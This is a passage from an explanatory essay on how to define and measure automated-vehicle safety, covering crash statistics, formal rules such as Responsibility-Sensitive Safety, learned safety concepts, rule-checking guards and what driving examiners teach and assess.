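At 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles, a rate close to those of recent years, the fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show that it matches human drivers. That distance has grown as US roads have become safer. It is 272 million miles at NHTSA's 2025 rate of 1.10, and 294 million at the estimated rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, reported in Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026).

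Waymo's 271 million miles would fall just short of the 2025 figure even if nobody had died. But in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit and killed by another car, whose driver fled, according to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. A count that ignores fault has to include that death, and with one death the same test requires about 431 million miles.

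The test is also hard for a good fleet to pass. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of completing 272 million miles without a death, and one ten times as safe would have a 74% chance.

These distances are rough, because the national rate mixes freeways, country roads and city streets. Koopman and Widen note that in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous types of road as on the safest, so the required distance could differ by as much.

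Less severe crashes are more common, so a fleet can be compared with human drivers sooner. At Waymo's human benchmark for serious injuries, it would need only about 14 million miles without such a crash. It is less certain whether fewer injuries will also mean fewer deaths. Koopman and Widen warn that a faulty software update could cause a cluster of severe crashes across the fleet before anyone could reverse it. The formula treats deaths as independent events, but they are not independent when thousands of cars run the same update.

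Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) makes a different, weaker complaint about sample size. It argues that direct comparison is limited because Waymo's mileage is tiny beside the three trillion miles Americans drive each year. But the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the smaller of the two samples. Waymo showed this by holding its own crashes and mileage fixed and varying the human mileage, and the margin of error hardly changed beyond 100 million human miles.

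### What an average can hide

Phil Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, accepts that an automated fleet should crash no more than human drivers do, but he doesn't think this is enough. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines that automated cars replace all human drivers and US road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000. In his scenario, all 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings in school zones, hit by speeding cars that have just run red lights. He thinks few people would call those cars safe, despite the drop in deaths.

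He calls such patterns risk hot spots. Some point to negligent driving. If a human driver killed someone by running a red light, a good record on other days would be no defence. Others shift risk from one group to another. Koopman and Widen quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who suggested that people may not accept a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, even though it saves 900 lives overall. The pedestrians would bear a new risk to make other people's travel safer.

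Defenders of the measure can answer part of this by counting in more detail. Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists, so its record shows no sign of a shift in risk onto any of these groups. A breakdown by age would also expose the school-crossing pattern. But each subdivision has fewer crashes to compare, and it might take many more miles to detect a difference for a small group, such as wheelchair users in one city. Victim counts also omit how the car was driving when it hit someone, and they omit cars that pass a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

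#### New cars and old ones

A second group of objections concerns what causes the reduction in crashes. Koopman and Widen describe a hypothetical automated fleet with 10% fewer deaths than human drivers. The whole reduction comes from automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The automated driver is worse than a person would be in the same car, but the braking masks the difference. They call this a risk subsidy.

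Waymo's defenders have good evidence on crashes. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than recent models with modern driver assistance (*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, 2026). Newer equipment therefore explains very little of the difference.

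The types of crash support the same conclusion. Waymo estimates that automatic emergency braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which make up about a quarter of all crashes. That would lower the total by roughly 12%, far less than 82%.

The human benchmark still includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a fleet can beat that average and be worse than a sober, attentive person. Waymo acknowledges that it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

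#### Public acceptance

Koopman also doubts that statistics will persuade the public after a shocking crash. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues, in which people would tolerate automated cars four to five times as safe as human drivers but found the risk broadly acceptable only at a hundred times. Waymo's 82% reduction means that human drivers have between five and six times as many injury crashes, so Waymo's cars would count as tolerable. One can reply that public alarm is not evidence of danger, and that people who reject a safer car will suffer more injuries. That reply answers general unease, but it is less convincing when people are alarmed by a pattern that engineers could fix at a reasonable cost.

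#### One number or several limits

Koopman instead proposes a set of minimum requirements, and a fleet must meet all of them, however well it does on any one. One is having no more crashes than comparable human-driven cars. The fleet must also drive as defensively as a competent professional, avoid substantially increasing risk for any identifiable group, have no unresolved safety defects, obey road rules except where a reasonable driver would depart from them, and avoid conduct that would count as negligence in a person.

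He still wants to keep counting crashes. If every car in a city drove like an average 18-year-old, for example, the roads could become much more dangerous, yet there might be no specific defect for a regulator to identify and order the company to fix. Only a comparison of crash rates would reveal the added danger.

In their paper on redefining safety, Koopman and Widen make a related criticism of engineering standards. ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions in road vehicles, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, where harm means injury to people. It does not explicitly require a total of the whole vehicle's risks. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, includes damage to property and the environment and recommends such a total, but lets the developer define "safe". Koopman and Widen want the definition of safety to also cover legal and ethical limits and the car's ability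 to recognise conditions it was not designed for and respond safely, since there is no driver on board to do so.

This broader definition is harder to check. Two people can check a crash rate and get the same answer, but they may disagree about whether a manoeuvre was negligent or a departure from the rules was justified. Applying the definition therefore requires either detailed rules or a trusted judge.

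### Why the UK did not propose a numerical target

When the UK government was drafting the safety standard for approving self-driving vehicles in Great Britain, some people it consulted wanted a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers or a record matching the safest few per cent of them. In the consultation it published on 17 June 2026, the government left out such a target and proposed the standard of a careful and competent human driver, set out in ten draft principles.

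One reason was a lack of data before approval. No self-driving vehicles operate at scale in Great Britain, and the government expects trials and pilots to remain too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term. Koopman and Widen give the UK death rate as one per 192 million miles, so the same test would need about 575 million miles without a death. A pilot of 100 cars, each driving 40,000 miles a year, would take about 144 years to cover that distance.

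A target for injuries would be more practical. At the human rate in Waymo's US benchmark, a fleet would need about 800,000 miles without an injury crash, which the same pilot could drive in less than three months. Any injuries would lengthen the test, and British rates may be lower, but the shortage of data is a much weaker argument against a target for injuries than against one for deaths.

The government's second reason applies to both. A target needs a reliable figure for the safety of human driving, and safety varies between types of road. Official statistics may not include the full range of collisions, and some police forces have had problems collecting data. The government expects little effect on national trends but says that local comparisons are less reliable. A pilot in a single town would need a local comparison. It would also be difficult to choose the level of the target, because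 a target set too high could keep out vehicles that would have reduced injuries.

The third reason is that collision figures lag behind the driving they measure. The government expects that, in the short to medium term, officials deciding whether to approve a vehicle would not yet know whether it had met the target. Waymo decides whether a new version of its software is ready by testing it against release criteria, and later uses crash rates to check whether that process worked. The UK plans to use outcomes in much the same way. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to report each year on how the approved fleet is performing, including whether it has made the roads safer.

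## The view that safety means keeping to formal rules

Crash figures are available only after the driving they measure, so supporters of formal rules want to prove beforehand that a car will not cause a crash.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, all from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, argue that logging test miles is not a practical way to prove that fatal crashes are rare enough, and they doubt that simulation can replace it. A simulator may predict one driving policy's crash rate accurately and still fail for the next policy, which might occasionally do something that confuses human drivers in a way nobody thought to simulate. Developers can also tune a car to pass a list of test scenarios without making it safe in others.

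A proof can cover situations that nobody has listed. If a car keeps enough distance to stop when the vehicle ahead brakes, it doesn't matter whether that vehicle brakes for a deer or a dropped mattress, as long as it brakes no harder than the proof assumes. After a software update, the developer only has to recheck that the car obeys the rule.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known set of such rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2017 as a mathematical reading of the duty of care. No car can make sure that nobody will hit it. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with traffic on all sides, has no escape if its neighbours swerve into it, and the only way to avoid ever being in that position is to stay parked. RSS therefore has a narrower aim, which is that the car should never cause a crash and should be able to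 compensate for other people's reasonable mistakes. It has five rules:

1. Do not hit the car ahead from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not take the right of way when another driver fails to give it.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another.

The mathematics turns each rule into a safe distance and a proper response, which is what a car must do when the gap falls below that distance. In the simplest case, one car follows another along a single lane. When the gap becomes too short, the follower has a fixed response time, during which it may still accelerate at up to a set rate. After that it must brake at a set rate or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it stops while the gap is still too short, it must not move off.

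The proof that the follower never hits the leader assumes that the drive begins with a safe gap. A crash cannot happen until the gap becomes unsafe, and at that moment the follower still has just enough room to complete the proper response without contact. The follower then either regains a safe gap or stops and waits for one, and the argument repeats.

In traffic, the car works out its response to each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest limit on its acceleration. This works because no response requires a car to speed up. If a car had to speed up to get away from someone approaching fast from behind, that duty could conflict with its duty to brake for the car in front.

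If every road user responded properly and stayed within the assumptions, there would be no crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this "utopia". They admit that the argument is trivial for a single lane, and extend it to lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and hidden areas.

#### The following distance

The minimum safe gap between the front of the following car and the rear of the leading car is

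d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here

- vᵣ is the speed of the following (rear) car and v_f the speed of the leading (front) car;
- ρ is the follower's response time;
- a is the most the follower may accelerate during that time;
- b is the least it will brake afterwards;
- B is the most the leader will brake.

The first two terms give the distance the follower covers before it starts to brake, and the third gives its braking distance from the higher speed it may have reached by then. The last term subtracts the leader's braking distance.

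Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The follower accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the leader brakes at 8 m/s². The follower covers 10.25 metres before braking, by which time it has reached 21 m/s, and another 21²/8, or about 55.1 metres, while braking. The leader needs 20²/16, or 25 metres, to stop. The safe gap is therefore about 40.4 metres, or about two seconds of driving at 20 m/s.

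Changing only the assumed braking moves the answer a long way:

| Follower brakes at least (m/s²) | Leader brakes at most (m/s²) | Safe gap (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 15.4 |
| 4 | 8 | 40.4 |
| 4 | 10 | 45.4 |
| 3 | 8 | 58.8 |
| 4 | No limit | 65.4 |

Engineers call a computed zone like this a safety envelope. A car that keeps to its envelope can always respond in time if the numbers used to compute it are right. How hard the particular car ahead can brake is unknown, so someone has to choose a figure. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose it, with different values for ice, rain and snow.

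### Why traffic law resists translation

RSS formalises a broad legal duty but leaves out most of the traffic code. Other researchers have tried to turn the code itself into formulas, but much of its wording makes this difficult. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) discusses the Uniform Vehicle Code, a model for US state traffic laws. The Code requires driving "as nearly as practicable" within one lane and keeping a "reasonable and prudent" following distance, but a planner needs that distance in metres.

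German law is closer to a formula. It requires a gap that is generally large enough to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025), a system that checks the driving decisions of a large language model, expresses this rule as a formula based on reaction time and the braking of both cars. But the rule does not specify how hard the vehicle ahead brakes, so the programmer has to decide, and the table above shows how much depends on that decision.

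Laws also have exceptions, and some appear only in court rulings. A Texas appeals court held that leaving the lane is not an offence when it is a prudent way to avoid a fallen branch or a straying cyclist. Florida courts presume that the rear driver in a rear-end crash was negligent, but the driver can rebut this by showing the car ahead stopped unexpectedly. A following car that obeys RSS would have to be ready for most such stops. D'Amato and colleagues conclude that the RSS following distance is considerably longer than the legal duty of care requires.

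Drivers may even break a clear rule out of necessity, if the danger is imminent, they have no reasonable lawful alternative, and the harm they avoid outweighs the harm they cause. A programmer can write "do not exceed the speed limit" in one line, but coding the necessity exception requires anticipating when a jury would excuse speeding.

Rules can also conflict. Outside business and residential districts, Nevada requires drivers to signal for at least 300 feet before turning, but it forbids driving more than 200 feet in a centre turn lane before a left turn. A driver who starts to signal when entering the turn lane cannot obey both rules.

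A more familiar case is a delivery van double-parked on a street with a solid centre line. Human drivers would mostly go round it, but if an automated car may never cross the line, it has to wait until the van leaves. For D'Amato and colleagues, whether the car may pass depends on the wording of the law. If the law allows crossing to avoid an "obstruction", the developer may count the van as one, and the car can pass when it is reasonably safe. If the law has no such exception, the car must wait, and a developer who thinks the rule is pointless should raise it with the regulator.

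### Ranking the rules

One way to settle such conflicts is to rank the rules. D'Amato and colleagues put the duty of care to every road user first, then active avoidance of collisions, then the traffic code. In their example, a pedestrian steps out in front of a car on a two-lane road with a double yellow line, and braking alone won't prevent a collision. If the other lane is empty, the car should cross the line. If another vehicle is coming, the car should brake as hard as it can and stay in its lane, even though it will hit the pedestrian, because swerving would breach its duty to the oncoming driver.

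This ranking spares engineers from calculating whose injury matters less, but it protects the oncoming driver's envelope, which is larger than the space in which a collision would happen. As written, it would forbid a swerve that saved the pedestrian and only forced the other driver to brake.

Engineers often write ranked rules in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens. One version, signal temporal logic, also measures how badly a car breaks a rule. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) uses it to express twelve driving rules. One rule requires a car always to keep a safe distance from a vehicle ahead in the same lane, unless that vehicle cut in within the last two seconds. The exception gives the car time to restore a safe gap, since a driver who cuts in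 can make the gap unsafe instantly.

Their planner compares two trajectories on the highest rule first and considers a lower rule only if they tie. The highest rules are to stay within the car's physical limits and avoid collisions, followed by making way for ambulances and keeping a distance. Lower rules cover staying in lane, giving way at junctions, the speed limit, comfort and the timetable. To make the search fast, the planner sorts violations of each rule into bands and combines the bands like the digits of a number, with the highest rule on the left. A trajectory with a worse band on a higher rule therefore loses, however late the alternative would make the car.

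At a simulated junction, the car moved aside for an ambulance and braked hard when an impatient driver cut in. The researchers also compared their method with the usual one, which optimises for one rule at a time and treats each result as fixed. The usual method failed to find a plan in 51.3% of 1,750 scenarios and took 4.9 seconds on average when it succeeded. The new method took 0.38 seconds, which is still too slow to match the car in the junction example, which updated its plan every 0.2 seconds.

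Someone still has to choose the order of the rules. In the list of twelve, staying in lane ranks above keeping to the timetable, so a car that followed the order strictly would stay stuck behind a broken-down vehicle. In their example of overtaking such a vehicle, Halder and colleagues reword the lane rule to judge trajectories on whether the car eventually returns to its lane. This solves the problem, but a person had to notice it first.

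Language models may reduce the work of writing formulas. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes TR2MTL, which used GPT-4 and an older model to translate German traffic rules and the international Vienna Convention on Road Traffic into temporal logic. A human or machine translator still has to replace words like "reasonable" with numbers that the rules do not give.

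### Objections to formal rules

#### Assumptions about other people

The guarantee holds only if other road users behave as assumed. In the worked example, a follower 40.4 metres behind is safe if the leader brakes at 8 m/s². If the leader brakes at 10 m/s², the gap may be five metres too short. If the leader hits a wall and stops almost at once, the gap may be 25 metres too short.

Other formal approaches make different assumptions. Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts*, use the term "safety concept" for any method that measures how safe a situation is and determines which actions are allowed in it. They compared the main ones:

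| Safety concept | A situation is unsafe if |
|---|---|
| Worst case | the other driver could force a collision whatever the car did |
| Forward reachable sets | any positions that the two cars could reach at the same time overlap |
| Safety Force Field | the cars could collide while carrying out their stopping procedures |
| RSS | the cars would collide if both braked at fixed rates |
| Contingency safety | the car could not stop without a collision if others moved as expected |
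| Constant motion | the cars would collide if both kept their speed and steering |

Each concept is consistent in its own terms, so mathematics alone cannot determine which to use. That depends on how people really drive.

#### Responsibility and safety

A rule that determines who is to blame for a crash may do little to protect people from injury. The Las Vegas shuttle obeyed a rule against hitting others, but the reversing truck still hit it.

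The fifth RSS rule partly addresses this objection because it would have required the shuttle to back away if it could do so without causing another crash. But a fleet that followed RSS perfectly could still be in many crashes that other people caused, and a regulator who counted only the fleet's violations would miss them.

Responsibility also depends on context. Leung and Bajcsy's team give the example of a car merging into a lane where another car is travelling fast. When they limited how sharply the car already in the lane could be expected to brake or steer, the calculated unsafe zone changed substantially, because the merging car now had to leave enough room. They argue that existing safety concepts mostly assign these responsibilities rigidly.

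#### Caution and traffic

More pessimistic assumptions strengthen the guarantee but slow everyone down. If all cars are five metres long and keep exactly the 40.4-metre gap at 20 m/s, a lane carries about 1,590 cars an hour. If they leave enough room to stop safely even if the car ahead stops instantly, it carries about 1,020. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that this extreme assumption would prevent normal traffic flow.

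Large envelopes can also make a car less safe. D'Amato and colleagues point out that a car which must stay out of everyone's envelope has fewer ways to escape when something goes wrong. In the pedestrian example, a bigger envelope around the oncoming vehicle would rule out the swerve even when that vehicle was far away.

### Learning the assumptions from driving data

One reply is to keep the mathematics and learn the assumptions from recorded driving. In *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations*, Leung, Veer and colleagues (2022) began with the worst-case concept, which treats an encounter as a game between a car trying to avoid a collision and a driver trying to cause one. A computer works backwards from collisions to find every situation in which the hostile driver can force one. The method is rigorous but impractical, because it marks a car travelling alongside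 in the next lane as a threat.

The researchers therefore used recordings of safe highway driving to learn how quickly people let their margin shrink. Let m be the margin between two cars, with m = 0 at contact. In its simplest form, the limit is

dm/dt ≥ −αm,

where dm/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a number fitted to the data. If α is 0.5 per second, a driver with 10 metres to spare may close the gap at up to 5 m/s, and one with 2 metres to spare at only 1 m/s. The study used a more elaborate version that also handles acceleration and steering, and fitted it as tightly as the recordings allowed. The game then ran again, but the other driver could choose only actions that left the automated car some way to stay within the learned limit.

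The team compared the concepts over a large grid of highway situations, looking two seconds ahead. The worst-case concept marked 10.92% of them as unsafe. The learned concept marked a further 0.15%, compared with 2.79% for constant motion and 2.52% for a braking concept inspired by RSS and the Safety Force Field. These extra warnings are false alarms, because the car could have avoided a collision in those two seconds even if the other driver had tried to hit it.

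The learned concept raised fewer false alarms than the braking concept and constant motion, but it lifted the worst-case warning slightly less often. It did so in 1.30% of situations, compared with 1.52% for the braking concept and 1.49% for constant motion.

The researchers then applied the concepts to recordings of real traffic on US 101 in Los Angeles. The recordings contain no collisions, so ideally no moment should score below zero, which counts as unsafe. The learned concept's lowest score was −0.37, though fewer than 5% of its scores were negative. The braking concept never scored below 0.13. Leung and colleagues consider the braking concept over-optimistic. They may be right, but crash-free recordings can reveal only false alarms, not missed dangers.

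The learned concept still fails if somebody drives outside the learned limits. It handles cars in pairs, and the researchers had not tested it in closed loop. It also depends on the people in the recordings having driven safely. If many of them followed too closely, the computer would learn that this is reasonable.

### Combining rules with learned policies

Waymo and Aurora already combine written rules with learned driving. Recent research applies rules at different stages.

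*RefineDrive* (2026) uses formal rules in training. Its reward first checks whether a planned trajectory passes three tests, which cover collisions, staying on the drivable area and the time left before a possible collision. Only a trajectory that passes all three earns points for progress. Those that fail still score higher for larger margins and later violations, so the policy can learn from a near miss. A parked car that passed the tests would score higher than a dangerous drive but lower than a safe one that made progress. The reward shapes what the policy learns, but it doesn't prevent the trained policy from breaking a rule on the road.

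*SanDRA* checks decisions while the car is driving. It applies traffic rules in a separate verification step because a language model given the rules in its prompt might misinterpret them.

Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, tested a similar check on TransFuser v6, a policy trained by imitation. They left the policy unchanged and added a guard with five rules, covering obstacles on the planned path, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and sharp steering at speed. The obstacle rule uses a stopping distance based on RSS. For several rules, the guard calculates the highest speed from which the car can stop in the distance available, √(2bd), where b is the car's braking deceleration and d is the distance. If the car brakes at 4 m/s² and a red light is 20 metres away, that speed is about 12.6 m/s. If the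 policy's command breaks a rule, the guard substitutes the nearest command that doesn't.

The tests used 100 pairs of short simulated routes. One route in each pair had a hazard of a familiar kind, and the other had the same hazard with a different appearance or layout. On the unfamiliar routes, the guard had these effects:

| Outcome | Policy alone | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Routes completed successfully | 70.7% | 81.3% |
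| Collisions with pedestrians (share of routes) | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Collisions with fixed objects (share of routes) | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Collisions with vehicles (share of routes) | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Penalties for driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The success rate for the policy alone came from a public leaderboard, but the researchers ran the guarded version themselves, so differences between the runs may account for some of the gain. On familiar routes, the guard lowered the success rate from 93.3% to 92.3%. It also made the car run out of time more often.

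The remaining collisions show that even explicit rules depend on what the car perceives. The guard can act only on hazards that the sensors and the network detect. It also cannot plan a route. In one test, the policy steered into the oncoming lane, no permitted command was left, and the guard stopped the car there. The benchmark recorded a timeout instead of a collision, but on a real road the stopped car would endanger oncoming traffic.

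## The careful and competent driver as the standard, and how learners are taught

A learner who stopped in the oncoming lane and stayed there would fail the driving test, even if nobody hit the car. Instructors and examiners have to define safe driving for people who cannot do it yet, and they all require more than avoiding collisions. Several regulators now similarly want automated vehicles to drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human.

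### What an instructor teaches

The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) runs the driving test in Great Britain. Its *Guide to assessment and marking* describes what examiners should expect of a candidate in each part of the drive, so it is a fair summary of what instructors have to teach.

Much of it concerns where to look. At every junction or hazard, candidates should follow a planned routine of checking the mirrors, signalling, taking up the right position, adjusting speed and looking for other traffic. They must also check their mirrors before any change of speed or direction.

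The right speed depends on how far the driver can see. A candidate should always be able to stop well within the distance that is visibly clear. A driver who takes ρ seconds to respond and then brakes at a rate b needs vρ + v²/(2b) metres to stop from speed v. The highest speed that allows a stop within a clear distance d is therefore

v = √(b²ρ² + 2bd) − bρ.

If the road is clear for 30 metres, and the driver responds in one second and brakes at 6 m/s², the highest speed from which the car can stop in that distance is 13.9 m/s, or about 31 mph. If rain halves the braking rate, that speed falls to about 24 mph.

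The formula covers the road ahead, but people can also enter the road from the side. DVSA expects candidates to leave plenty of room when they pass stationary vehicles and to be ready to stop, because a door may open or a child may run out. If a child might appear 10 metres ahead, the same formula limits speed to about 15 mph on a dry road. Few people slow down that much for every parked van, so the instructor also has to teach learners which vans to slow down for, such as one with a ball rolling out from behind it.

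Learners must also take account of what other people are trying to do. A candidate turning right, across oncoming traffic, should not make other vehicles stop, slow down or swerve. If something blocks their side of a narrow road, candidates should be prepared to wait for oncoming vehicles. At a zebra crossing, they should slow down even if someone is only waiting at the kerb. Signals should be clear and early. Candidates should never beckon pedestrians across, because a pedestrian who trusts the gesture may step in front of another driver who hasn't stopped.

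### How a candidate fails without touching anything

Examiners compare what the candidate does with the expected outcome and grade any shortfall.

| Grade | Meaning | Example | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not worth recording | A trivial departure that does not compromise safety | Turning the steering wheel while stationary | None |
| Driving fault | Driving that falls short of a safe and competent driver's | Looking before pulling out, but misjudging the distance of a car, which slows down safely | 16 or more fail the candidate |
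| Serious fault | Potential danger or a breach of the law | Pulling out without looking properly, unaware of anyone who might be there | One fails the candidate |
| Dangerous fault | Actual danger to people or property | Pulling out without looking properly, so that the examiner has to prevent a collision | One fails the candidate |

The examiner's grade depends on whether the candidate's behaviour would have been safe if somebody had been coming, so a candidate can commit a serious fault on an empty road. Someone who pulls out without looking fails even if nothing was coming, while someone who looks, misjudges the gap and makes another driver slow down gets only a driving fault. Counting crashes would not distinguish these two candidates, and counting the people they inconvenienced would wrongly rank the second as worse.

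Other serious faults include following another vehicle with little margin for error, failing to give a signal that other people need, and stopping to wait when it is safe and reasonable to go. A car that avoided collisions by never moving would therefore fail too. DVSA thinks hesitation is unlikely to become dangerous in itself unless it encourages other people to take risks.

In the driving test, good driving elsewhere cannot make up for a serious fault. Examiners imagine that the rest of the drive was perfect and ask whether this fault alone should fail the candidate. The reward function published with CARLA instead adds everything up, so 500 metres of progress can outweigh a crash. Small faults in the test also add up, but good driving never cancels them. One late mirror check is a driving fault, but an examiner may record a serious fault if the candidate habitually neglects the mirrors.

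### Does hazard training prevent crashes?

Passing the driving test does not guarantee safe driving. According to the National Academies' *Predicting High-Risk Drivers* (2025), 97% of teenagers pass within two attempts, but nearly a third of newly licensed teenagers crash within a year. *Evaluation of the Safety Benefits of the Risk Awareness and Perception Training* (Thomas, Rilea and colleagues, 2016) cites an analysis of police reports on crashes involving drivers aged 16 to 19, in which the main failures were inadequate looking (43.6%), poor attention (23.0%) and badly managed speed (20.8%).

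Hazard perception is the ability to anticipate situations that may lead to a collision. Earlier studies found that a short computer course, Risk Awareness and Perception Training, made new drivers more likely to look towards places where a hazard might appear. Thomas and colleagues wanted to know whether the course also prevented crashes.

Researchers recruited 5,251 drivers aged 16 to 18 who had just passed their road test at one of six California licensing offices. Each office alternated weekly between giving all participants a hazard test followed by the course and giving them only the test. The researchers then checked official crash records for the following 12 months.

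People who took the course identified an average of 2.0 main hazards across nine scenarios beforehand and 6.8 afterwards. The comparison group did not repeat the test, so some of that improvement may have come from practice. The effect on crashes was much less clear:

| Group | Crashes per 100 drivers, no course | Crashes per 100 drivers, course |
|---|---|---|
| Males, 16 | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| Males, 17 | 12.9 | 7.4 |
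| Males, 18 | 11.6 | 7.5 |
| Females, 16 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Females, 17 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| Females, 18 | 8.3 | 10.0 |

The course had no significant effect on crashes for the participants as a whole. Among males, it was associated with 23.7% fewer crashes, a difference that chance alone would produce only about 2% of the time. Among females, it was associated with 10.7% more crashes, which chance could easily explain. The researchers had planned to compare the sexes, so the result for males is more credible than one found by searching through subgroups. But they could not explain the difference between the sexes, and the course had no detectable effect on traffic violations or on the time before a driver's first crash. Participants' hazard scores also did not predict who would crash.

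Other evidence does link hazard tests to crashes. NHTSA cites research by Horswill and colleagues in which new drivers who failed a hazard test when they got their licence were more likely to crash over the next year. *Hazard Perception and Prediction test for walking, riding a bike and driving a car* cites an estimate that adding such a test to the UK licensing process reduced crashes other than those at low speed. A test could reduce crashes by delaying weak candidates or making everyone practise, even if a short course after the licence did little to prevent them.

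The 2025 study for the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, randomly assigned 1,512 teenage learners in Washington State to hazard training or to a control group. The trained group's average test score rose from 40% to 63%, and the learners still had the skills 65 days later. A phone app recorded 17 fewer distractions per 100 miles in the trained group than in the control group. This is evidence that the training also changed how they drove, but the National Academies call for further research on crashes during the first year of driving alone.

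NHTSA describes a review of 19 studies of hazard training for young drivers. Hazard perception improved in all 19, but none measured crashes, and NHTSA gives the method two stars out of five for effectiveness. Individual feedback has not been clearly shown to reduce crashes either. *Can Adolescent Drivers' Motor Vehicle Crash Risk Be Reduced by Pre-Licensure Intervention?* reports a trial with 458 teenagers that combined supervised practice directed by parents with an on-road assessment and feedback. The difference in crashes was not statistically significant.

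Larger or better-controlled trials may settle the question. NHTSA has planned a repeat of the California study with about 10,000 teenagers, in which the control group would watch a video about vehicle maintenance. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training for reducing crash risk in novice adolescent drivers* describes a trial that will randomly assign 999 Pennsylvania learners to professional lessons on the road, online hazard training or an unrelated online course. For now, there is good evidence that people can learn to spot hazards quickly, but only weak evidence that this keeps them from crashing.

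### How developers teach and test a policy

Each of an instructor's tools has a counterpart in the training of a driving policy.

| Tool | For a learner | For a driving policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | "Check your mirrors before you signal" | A formula in the planner, a term in the reward function or a guard that blocks some commands |
| Demonstration | The instructor drives and the learner watches | Imitation learning from recorded drives |
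| Correction | "You were too close to that cyclist" | DAgger, in which an expert labels what the policy should have done in the situations it reached |
| Examination | A drive on public roads with an examiner | Closed-loop tests in simulation, on a track and on the road |

Some instructors also ask learners to say aloud what they see and what they expect to happen. Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025), in *Being good (at driving)*, mention a machine version called digital commentary driving, in which an automated car supplies data throughout a trip to create a narrative of its driving. This record could help an assessor tell whether the car slowed for a pedestrian at the kerb or for an unrelated reason.

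Correction matters because a policy's own errors take it into positions that demonstrations rarely cover. Learner drivers have a related problem. Safety+Health's *Teen drivers' crash risk spikes after learner's permit period ends* describes a study in which teenagers' rates of crashes, near misses and risky driving were close to their parents' while they were learning, then rose abruptly once they drove alone. One of the researchers said that teenagers cannot learn some skills while a parent is in the car.

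The two problems have partly different causes. A teenager driving alone may know the safe speed and ignore it, and the study found that risky driving rose among males after they got their licences. A driving policy doesn't take risks to impress friends, but its own actions may lead to situations that its training didn't cover.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A 17-year-old who has never driven has spent years as a pedestrian and a passenger, and already knows that a child may be running after a ball and that hitting the child is worse than hitting a bollard. Learners also fear being hurt, which gives them a reason not to crash. A driving policy has neither this knowledge nor a reason to avoid crashing unless its developers supply them. Developers can supply some of the knowledge by starting from a model trained on images and text, like the one Waymo uses to interpret unusual scenes,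 but they still have to make sure that the knowledge influences the driving.

People can also apply a lesson to new situations. After one warning about passing a cyclist too closely, a learner will probably give a horse more room as well. A policy may instead copy something that only accompanies the right behaviour in its examples. Suppose most of the recorded drivers who stopped at a crossing were behind a car that had already stopped. "Stop when the car ahead stops" would fit the recordings almost as well as "stop when someone is crossing". A policy that learned the first rule would drive through the crossing when there was no car ahead, even if someone was crossing.

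The tests by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues suggest that this kind of weakness is real but do not establish its cause. Their policy succeeded much less often when familiar kinds of hazard had a different appearance or layout.

This makes a short test less informative about a machine than about a person. A British driving test lasts about 40 minutes, and the examiner has to use it to judge how somebody will drive for decades. The examiner assumes that a person who gives way properly at three junctions understands giving way. Even for people, the test is a weak predictor of safety. The examiner needs to test an automated vehicle at many more junctions, with different weather, road markings and kinds of road user.

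Automated vehicles are easier to test than learners in some ways. Testers can put a driving policy through thousands of simulated drives, including emergencies too dangerous to stage with a learner, and the results apply to every car with the same software and equipment. The policy also won't drive less carefully because the examiner is no longer in the car. But an update can quickly change how the whole fleet drives, so a pass may not stay valid for long.

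### How regulators have adopted the standard

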